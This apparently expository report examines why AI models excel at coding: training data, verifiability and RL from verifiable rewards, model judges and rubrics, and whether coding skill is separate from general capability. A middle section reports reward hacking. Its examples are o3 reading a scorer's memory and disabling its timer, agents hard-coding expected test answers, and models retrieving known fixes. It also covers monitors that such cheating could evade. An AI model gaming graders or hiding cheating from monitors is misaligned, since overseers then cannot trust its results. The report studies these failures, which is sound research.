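The follow-up gives the substrate argument little support, even though the best agent did nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. All six agents are software, yet their average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. On the Python repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the same two were less than two points apart. Being software therefore cannot explain the gap between them on unfamiliar languages. Practice might explain it, since the training data of the strongest agents is secret and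 Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that it included these languages.

### Rare or just difficult

Esoteric languages are hard to use by design. A good Python programmer would also struggle with Brainfuck after reading its manual, although neither study measured how well people do. Some of the gap between models' performance in Python and in Brainfuck must therefore come from the language itself, however much Brainfuck is in the training data.

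Sharma and Chopra reply that models now solve olympiad mathematics and open research problems, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce their scores almost to zero. But those successes came in familiar notations, and they don't show how hard it is to express a simple idea in Brainfuck. The pattern of errors is more useful but inconclusive evidence. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave the wrong answer, while most of its programs in the other three languages broke the language's rules and never ran. Sharma and Chopra link the failures to run to the greater scarcity of code in those three languages. But by their count, Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, one of the three, so the design of each language may explain the errors at least as well. They acknowledge that proof would require comparing models trained on different amounts of an invented language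 of fixed difficulty.

FORM comes closer to a fair test, because its designer meant it to be useful. Jos Vermaseren developed it in 1984 to handle very large algebraic expressions, and particle physicists still depend on it. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) gave several open-weight models one attempt at each FORM task. On a set of 100 tasks, without documentation, none of the models wrote a program that ran, even though the largest had 756 billion parameters. On a set of more self-contained problems, the three strongest models each solved between 7 and 9 of the 22 that had a definite answer. Chargeishvili infers from the failures that FORM is nearly absent from training data, but that inference can't then be used as evidence that missing data caused the failures. The partial successes also suggest that the larger models had seen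 some FORM.

Chargeishvili's training experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed the training data and kept the same model. That model, Qwen3-8B, is small enough to fine-tune on a single chip in about 35 minutes. On 664 FORM tasks with one correct output, it scored 0% before training and 97.7% after training on 4,633 examples. The best of the much larger models scored 75.5% when given a syntax guide. Qwen3-8B's scores on three general tests fell by at most 2.6 points. Its initial failure was evidently due mainly to a lack of examples, rather than to FORM being too hard for it.

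The 97.7% applies to tasks much like those in the training set. On exercises from an independent tutorial, the fine-tuned model got 14.6% right, and no model got more than 22.0%. To obtain the training examples, Chargeishvili had a larger model write many of the candidate programs, ran the candidates in FORM, and discarded those that failed. Developers can use this method to produce much of the data missing from public sources, provided a computer can check the work.

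### Why volume is not enough

Law, medicine and fiction also have vast amounts of text, so volume alone can't explain why AI systems would be especially strong at code. The Olmo team had seven times as many tokens of academic PDFs as of GitHub code, and its final mixture still contained twice as many PDF tokens as code tokens. If volume determined ability, the model should have become better at academic work than at programming.

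The training-data explanation is more plausible if the form of the text matters as well as the amount. In the FORM experiments, a model trained on 2,316 examples that mixed exercises, open-ended programs and questions about the language wrote programs that ran 83.2% of the time on one set of open-ended tasks. Training on 2,465 examples that were all exercises with fixed answers gave 26.7%. Law shows a similar effect. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, including new legal datasets. These contained regulations and 5.4 million case summaries, but also many questions with answers, such as whether a contract clause is of a certain type. The legal datasets raised the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%.

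Some of that gain comes from several of the datasets closely resembling LegalBench's own tasks. Still, the gain suggests that models were weaker at law than they needed to be, partly because nobody had prepared legal text in a form that suited them. Programmers produce much of the equivalent for code as part of their normal work, when they file a bug report, fix the bug and add a test. They can do this because code can be run, so code data is rich partly because code can be verified.

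Even with rich training data, the Olmo model had limited programming ability after pretraining. Before any RL, its larger version scored 65.8% on HumanEval, a test of short functions, but 2.0% on a set of programming-contest problems. Seed, the strongest coder in the comparison, scored 13.0% on the contest problems. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and greater size would raise their scores. But pretraining on code had mostly taught them to write short, familiar pieces of it, so much of what today's coding agents can do must come from greater scale or from training after pretraining.

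## Why tasks that can be checked automatically are learned faster

Pretraining teaches a model to continue the kind of code that people publish. Reinforcement learning can then teach it to write programs that work, as long as something can grade its attempts. Models may be further ahead in programming than in other skills because a computer can easily do this grading.

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, and some claims take far longer to check than to make. Someone can quickly recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

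From this Wei derives "verifier's law". "The ease of training AI to solve a task", Wei writes, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve "all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify". A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
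4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, as well as accept or reject them.

The word "proportional" is imprecise here, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity in the law. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that hard-to-grade benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with. *Benchmarking Real Work* raises a similar problem with HCAST, a collection of software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. HCAST contains too few hard-to-grade tasks, so it may overstate what models can do on long projects.

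Some tasks become easier to check with preparation in advance. A program can't easily check a solution to a competition mathematics problem by itself, but with an answer key it only has to compare two expressions. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such a key "privileged information" because the grader has it during training and the model does not.

The tests that programmers add when they fix bugs can also be used to grade an AI system's attempts at the same fixes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a system that turns GitHub records into reinforcement-learning tasks. For the calendar program that showed the wrong day in New Zealand, the system separates the programmer's repair from the new test, returns the project to its state before the repair, and uses the test for grading. It accepts the test only if the broken program fails it and the repaired one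 passes.

### One round of training

RL with graders of this kind is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the subject of Kyars's online reference book *What is RLVR?* According to *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains*, a developer needs a grader, a supply of tasks at the right difficulty, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the model's code can run safely.

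Suppose the task is to repair the calendar program. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The sandbox runs the tests on each result. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

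With two passes in eight attempts, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failing attempt −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These values determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens, so rare successes count for more. A single pass in eight attempts would get +2.65, whereas seven passes would get +0.38 each.

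In the basic method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt includes a search through the wrong folder, training reinforces the search along with the repair. It takes many attempts for training to reinforce useful steps more than useless ones, because useless searches also appear in failed attempts.

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the share of groups that contain both a pass and a failure is

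1 − (1 − *q*)⁸ − *q*⁸

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 57% |
| 99 in 100 | 7.7% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand attempts for each group it can learn from, so even a perfect checker is of little use until some attempts succeed. Pretraining or worked examples can help the model reach those first successes, as a few thousand examples did for the small model that learned FORM.

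Partial credit is another solution, and it changes which tasks seem checkable. Twelve models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an AI safety experiment in which two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to persuade a judge of what the digit is. Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, but scores on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that it would have been hard to rank them even with this list. Someone judging from those attempts might have concluded that the task was unsuited to automatic grading, when the models were actually too weak to produce anything worth grading.

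Grading code also takes time. Tests of small functions finish within a few seconds, which meets Wei's condition, but for agents that work on whole projects, running the tests is still "an important efficiency bottleneck" in training, according to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026).

### A theory of why code is easy to learn

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the feedback a task gives limits machine learning more than the size of the model does. Code has strict syntax, so a computer can reject a malformed program at once. Many errors in code have a definite location. For example, a compiler can identify the line where a program adds a number to a word. Pieces of code also keep their meaning when they are moved, so what a model learns about sorting in one project applies in the next. Zhao ranks tasks on five levels by the feedback they give.

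| Level | Feedback | One of Zhao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that could separate right from wrong | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop |
| 1 | The target moves in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Informative on average but noisy | Spam detection |
| 3 | Can refute an answer but never confirm it | Program testing |
| 4 | An immediate, definite verdict on every answer | Checking a formal proof |

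Zhao's view of RL is less favourable than Wei's. A pass or a failure carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show where the program went wrong, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. The more predictable the result, the less information it carries on average. At a success rate of one in four, the average is 0.81 bits, and at one in a thousand it is about 0.011. Zhao holds that RL works on code only because pretraining has prepared the model and because compilers and tests can guide it.

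Zhao also doubts that the volume of training data alone explains models' skill at code, citing programs that learn board games. These programs can play against themselves without limit but don't acquire skills that carry over to other tasks.

The theory has several weak points. Zhao reports no experiments, although one could test the ranking by checking whether tasks on higher levels improve more predictably with scale, given the same kind of model and the same amount of data. Feedback at every token is also not special to code, since a model trained on poems gets it too. The compiler affects which programs are in the training data, because people seldom publish programs that don't compile, but it plays no part in the feedback at each token.

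Zhao is inconsistent about tests. The table of levels puts program testing on level 3, but the text lists test suites among the tools that give code level 4 feedback. This matters because RL on code relies mostly on tests, which can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right on inputs nobody tried. Zhao also writes that language models "cannot prove mathematical theorems". That is false of today's models and fits badly with Zhao's theory, which puts formal proof on the top level and predicts steady progress there.

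The one bit of information that RL gets from each attempt may also be more useful than Zhao suggests. Predicting the next token teaches a model to write what programmers write, including their mistakes. A test result gives information about the model's own program that no published text contains, so RL can reinforce solutions that nobody has written before.

### What makes other work hard to check

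Tasks can fail Wei's conditions for different reasons, and some are easier to overcome than others. If the only problem is that checking is expensive, a developer with enough money can pay for it. If results take years to arrive, a developer can ask a model about past decisions whose outcomes are known, although records of those decisions show only what followed from the option people chose, not what would have followed from the options they rejected. More money or time helps least when experts disagree about what a good answer is.

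A check can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from people. The note says the step from safe to direct feedback is smaller in trading, where a developer can train a model on a pretend portfolio and then on a real one, with only money at risk.

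The table applies these distinctions to five fields.

| Field | What can check the work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Tests, within seconds or minutes | Tests cover only part of what users want |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | Someone must confirm that the formal statement means what was intended |
| Law | Expert readers, or a court years later | Experts disagree, and most documents never reach a court |
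| Management | Later results such as profit | Many other causes affect the result |
| Laboratory science | Experiments | Each one takes time and materials, and some are dangerous |

Formal mathematics meets the conditions better than programming does, because a proof checker covers every case of a theorem, while a test covers only the inputs its author thought of. Models may nonetheless be no better at formal proofs than at programs, because pretraining data contains far fewer formal proofs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) names coding and mathematics as the two domains where RL has driven gains. The progress in mathematics supports the verifiability explanation, since being a program gives a model no obvious advantage in solving ordinary mathematics problems.

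The ease of checking a task can vary as much within a field as between fields. In law, the type of a contract clause can be checked against an answer key, but whether the clause will protect the client may stay unknown for years. In management, a document on company culture is hard to grade, though its effect on profit is measurable in principle.

Software also has plenty of work that is hard to check. Wei's example of an easy check is that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. They can see whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or would fail with ten times as many users. The verifiability explanation therefore predicts that AI will be strong at the parts of software work that tests can grade, and at similar parts of other fields, rather than at software in general.

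A model can also easily check its work on some tasks outside programming, even if nobody has built a grader for training. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of web search, where opening a link shows whether the page exists. An agent can repeat such checks until it accepts the result, but it usually lacks the answer key its trainers had and has to write its own tests from the user's instructions. If it has misunderstood the instructions, its tests will contain the same mistake as its program.

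### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Getting a high score by exploiting the grader is called reward hacking, and coding offers many opportunities for it because the model often works on the same computer as the tests.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's model o3. In one, METR asked o3 to make a calculation run fast on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct result for comparison, and o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for that result and returned it. The code also stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time, which made the code seem almost infinitely fast. When asked ten times whether this plan matched the user's intent, o3 answered "no" every time.

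METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks, and on one of those tasks it eventually happened in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Instructions against cheating made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results in which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs on one task with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the rise to 95% could be chance. No wording METR tested brought the figure below 70%.

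Models don't receive a reward for their scores in METR's tests, so they must have acquired the habit earlier, most likely in training. In a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero cites supporting work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that as training went on, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over what people had told it to do.

The problem persists in newer models. Rogero cites a June 2026 analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An automated auditor examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs, and judged that in 63% of the successes the model had found a known solution rather than working one out. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The studies in Rogero's review disagree about whether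 stronger models generally cheat more.

One of the studies that found less cheating in stronger models is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). It contains 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see one set of tests, which try each feature separately. A hidden set combines the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

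gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates also grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that looked up the expected answers to the test inputs.

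That was plainly cheating, but a gap in SpecBench need not be. An honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together, and the benchmark counts both as reward hacking. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, too. What the results do establish is that visible tests become a worse guide to quality as projects grow, even when they are the only thing a busy developer looks at. (Passing code can have other faults as well, such as being too messy for a project to accept.)

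Graders also make mistakes when the model isn't cheating. The Qwen Team examined tasks built from GitHub and found that some instructions referred to private discussions the model could not read, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. Such faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved. So in some groups where all eight attempts fail, the grader may have rejected a correct solution.

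The team's remedy is the closest here to an experiment on the quality of checking. The team used an AI judge to remove faulty tasks and a monitor to catch suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original repair. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of solving tasks by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of solving them honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all attempts, the total score fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model had become much better at solving tasks honestly. Better grading evidently produced better programming, as the verifiability explanation predicts. But the team changed the choice of tasks and the monitoring together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

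METR warns that punishing a model for the cheating a monitor detects can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and recommends fixing the scoring program where possible. The Qwen Team expects these fixes never to end, because better models will find weaknesses that earlier ones could not.

### Grading work that has no tests

If developers could grade essays, designs and research plans as easily as they grade code, programming would lose much of its advantage. They have tried to do this with model judges and rubrics. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's work, usually against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that breaks one vague question into several narrower ones.

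The Qwen Team uses rubrics for web pages because tests can't measure appearance and ease of use well. A judge scores each page on function, appearance, layout and ease of use. Longer code could mislead a judge that only read the code, so the team built one that opens the page in a browser and clicks through it as a visitor would. This change accounted for part of the improvement.

The team sees the same trade-off in every kind of grader. Tests can grade millions of attempts and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what a user wants. Model judges can also grade at that scale and consider much more, but a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Human experts consider more and are harder to exploit, but they are far too slow to grade so many attempts. The team also trained models on feedback from real users, which raised scores on one private benchmark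 of coding agents by 13.3 percentage points. But that feedback comes from people who already use AI to code, so it improves grading most in coding, which was already ahead.

Models can be unreliable judges of writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a Meta experiment in which researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and compared an AI-written replacement with the original. Model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When a judge used a standard rubric, it gave the replacement the higher score every time. A model trained to score well with these judges would learn to write less like experts.

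Meta then built rubrics that agreed better with expert writing, and reported large gains for a model trained on them. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that the team had solved the problem of "AI slop", or bland machine-made text. The human evaluation consisted of 38 judgments, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of rubric matters, but it is much too small to show that models can now learn good academic writing this way.

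A rubric may also fail because a model works out what it rewards. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to please a judge whose rubric they could not see. The agents submitted instructions for producing samples, studied the scores and tried again. Leading models generally did better when they could consult the judge more often, although Anthropic's Fable 5, which did best when given few scores, did not improve further when given the most. This skill is useful for learning what a client wants, but it would work equally well for learning what an unreliable judge mistakes for quality. METR expects that RL with a judge will teach models to convince the judge.

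Developers increasingly use models to judge programming work too. *Before the Rollout Ends* describes reward models that score an agent's work without running any tests, partly because tests are slow to run and partly because their results are sometimes wrong. When developers rely on these scores, coding loses some of the advantage of being checkable by running the program. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that RL for both research and coding is often limited more by the difficulty of verifying agents' work than by the agents' raw ability.

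Models still do much better on tasks with automatic checks than on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks with a definite result but did worse when the work called for judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result is more informative because designing a test for an AI system is technical work about software, and the substrate argument and the abundance of published AI research both suggest that models should be good at it. Poor feedback explains the failure better, though designing a useful evaluation may also require knowledge of METR's needs that no outsider has, human or machine.

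## Whether coding skill is separate from general skill

Models that do well on coding tests usually do well on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning too. If a single ability determined all these scores, training a model to code would make it better at everything, and no developer could make a model particularly strong at coding. If the skills are separate, models may be good at coding mainly because developers worked on improving that skill.

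### One large component and one small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 39 benchmarks into a single scale. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

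The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight on it, and the weights are similar: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.28 for competition mathematics, and 0.29 and 0.23 for two coding benchmarks. A model that scores highly on this component is therefore good at code, science and mathematics.

The second component is barely larger than the components that appear in random data of the same shape. It gives positive weight to tests in which an agent does simulated office work or operates a computer through its screen, and negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". SWE-bench Verified is not among the seven benchmarks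 that carry most of the weight. The component is therefore modest evidence that agentic skill can vary separately from skill at vision and mathematics, and weaker evidence about coding skill.

Other studies find an even larger general component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But part of any such factor is progress over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, the older ones are better at both reading and running, even though practising one does little for the other. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for this using 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard. The main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment, although the sample was too small to rule out that the adjustment made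 no difference.

Zhu also tried to predict each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks on the leaderboard. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The factors therefore contain a little information that a single score lacks, but their advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well.

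The general component may be weakening as developers specialise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that, on four benchmarks, this component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, so the fall could easily be due to which models were included.

Epoch AI has also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps these figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them as they appear here.) If coding were a largely separate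 skill, coding benchmarks should agree with one another much more than with mathematics benchmarks. The small gap is evidence against that, but the 0.79 median covers all categories rather than coding alone, and some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

### Claude's lead in software

A more direct way to look for a coding specialist is to score models on software benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the group does this. The general index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

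score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To calculate the software version, SWE-ECI, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's *D* and *α* from the general index and finds the *C* that best fits the model's software scores. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a SWE-ECI of 160 does as well on software as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

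Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that, by this measure, most generations of Claude have been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict. In mathematics, though, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores.

The split in software continued in later models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166, a Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher SWE-ECI, 167. These gaps are small. By late October, a routine revision by Epoch AI had raised Fable 5.1's general score by two points, to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

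Other scales rank the same models differently. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 3 points on a coding index and by 5 on a general one, so Astra's general lead depends on whose index one uses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state of the art in software engineering. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

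Claude's strength in software has lasted much longer than its weakness in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. The weakness was evidently not inherent in how Anthropic makes models. Either Anthropic worked on mathematics, or a general improvement in its models also made them better at mathematics.

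### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability, not individual skills. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately. Models still improve at many things together because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve all of them.

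AI skill has sometimes looked specific to one task and sometimes general. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned from fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark scores, so a large general component does not show which one is real. Krakauer draws a similar distinction in human intelligence, where a general factor can conveniently summarise test results without causing them. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks, though they might buy such tasks even if training on them also improved other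 skills.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. A model's general score should predict its result in the deep world, while even the best models might do badly in the contingent world. Epoch AI now plots scores on a board game, Earthborne Rangers, against the scores the ECI predicts. Video games offer similar evidence. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

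That would favour the deep world if nobody had trained models on the game or on others like it, but outsiders can't check whether anyone did. Researchers are also more likely to notice benchmarks that the leading models fail, so a collection of unusual tests may exaggerate how badly skills transfer.

### Training one skill and testing others

Experiments avoid some of this uncertainty, because researchers can train a model on one skill and see which others improve. Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives percentage scores.

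| Test | Before | After RL on mathematics | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

RL on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points without any programming tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the two skills being entirely separate. The mathematics score rose much more, by 43 points. The copy trained to imitate solutions improved almost as much at mathematics but became worse at programming, so the training method matters as well as the subject. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal patterns less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved other skills. Some of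 the gains may also come from learning to give answers in a usable form, especially on the conversation test, where the original model scored only 10%.

Skill seems to transfer more easily from open-ended chat to mathematics and code than in the other direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared RL on mathematics, graded by an automatic checker, with RL on ordinary chat requests, graded by a reward model. The chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as the mathematics training did. Open-ended work improved only with a reward model, and improved more when the training requests were more open-ended. The result helps explain why models trained mainly on checkable tasks could lag at tasks that need judgment. It also weakens the verifiability explanation, because gains in code didn't require a checker. However, the experiments used small models that gave single answers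 without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for long agentic tasks.

Agents can also get better at software engineering by practising office work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and similar tools, with no software engineering. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on new tasks of the same kind, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. It also ran formal tests more often, in 73.3% of its attempts at software repairs, compared with 37.5% before training. This was a single training run, and it began by having the model imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the new habits may have come from that model rather than from reinforcement learning.

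A later experiment from the same company, Surge AI, used coding tasks only. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gave Kimi K2.7 Code 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward for changing an existing project was

reward = share of the requested checks passed, or 0 if the change broke anything that worked before

An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke an existing feature scored 0. After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, and it completed 5 of 20 very large projects, up from 1.

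The original model's failed attempts were usually close to correct. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of adding new features to existing projects, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Training taught it to keep track of every requirement, test against the instructions rather than its own program, and avoid breaking what already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training improved how the model finishes work more than it added to its knowledge of software. These habits should also help with other work, such as writing a legal brief, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do, because all six benchmarks involve coding or other work on a command line.

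In both the mathematics and the office experiments, the trained skill improved several times as much as programming did. Percentage points are a crude unit, but differences this large suggest that developers who want a model to program well still have to train it on programming.

### What developers pay for

There is some evidence that AI developers invest in coding skill because it sells. The commentary in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Anthropic as betting that customers in software engineering, cybersecurity and document production will pay a premium for larger, slower models. Several companies sell coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. AI developers also use these agents themselves. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared. This fits the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher.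 But companies also spend more on coding agents once the agents become useful, so this spending may be as much a result of coding skill as a cause of it.

*How to game the METR plot* offers evidence about which skills developers train. It concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. During 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Most of the candidates for those 14 were cybersecurity contests or ML engineering, which OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting in its Codex models. The essay argues that the chart measures skills developers were already working on and therefore provides little evidence about other skills. It doesn't accuse developers of training for the chart. A METR researcher replied that the limited number and range of tasks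 was among the main reasons people misread the results.

In a coding experiment, Surge AI's researchers used 1,700 tasks and 64 chips to substantially improve a model that its developer had already specialised for code. A leading laboratory can afford to invest far more.

Investment explains the differences between developers fairly well. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models are better at software than their general scores predict. OpenAI is harder to explain, since it also wants strong coding models but Astra's software score is below its general score. OpenAI may have invested less in code than Anthropic did, or its investment may have produced less improvement. Investment is a weaker explanation of why AI systems in general are good at code, because no leading developer has neglected code and could serve as a comparison.

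### Models compared with models

None of these statistics compares models with people. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on both a programming test and a law test, while human experts score 30 in programming and 90 in law. The correlation between the two tests would be 1, and a component analysis would show a single general ability. Yet all three models would score above the experts in programming and far below them in law. Adding 20 points to every model's programming score would widen their lead in programming without changing the correlation.

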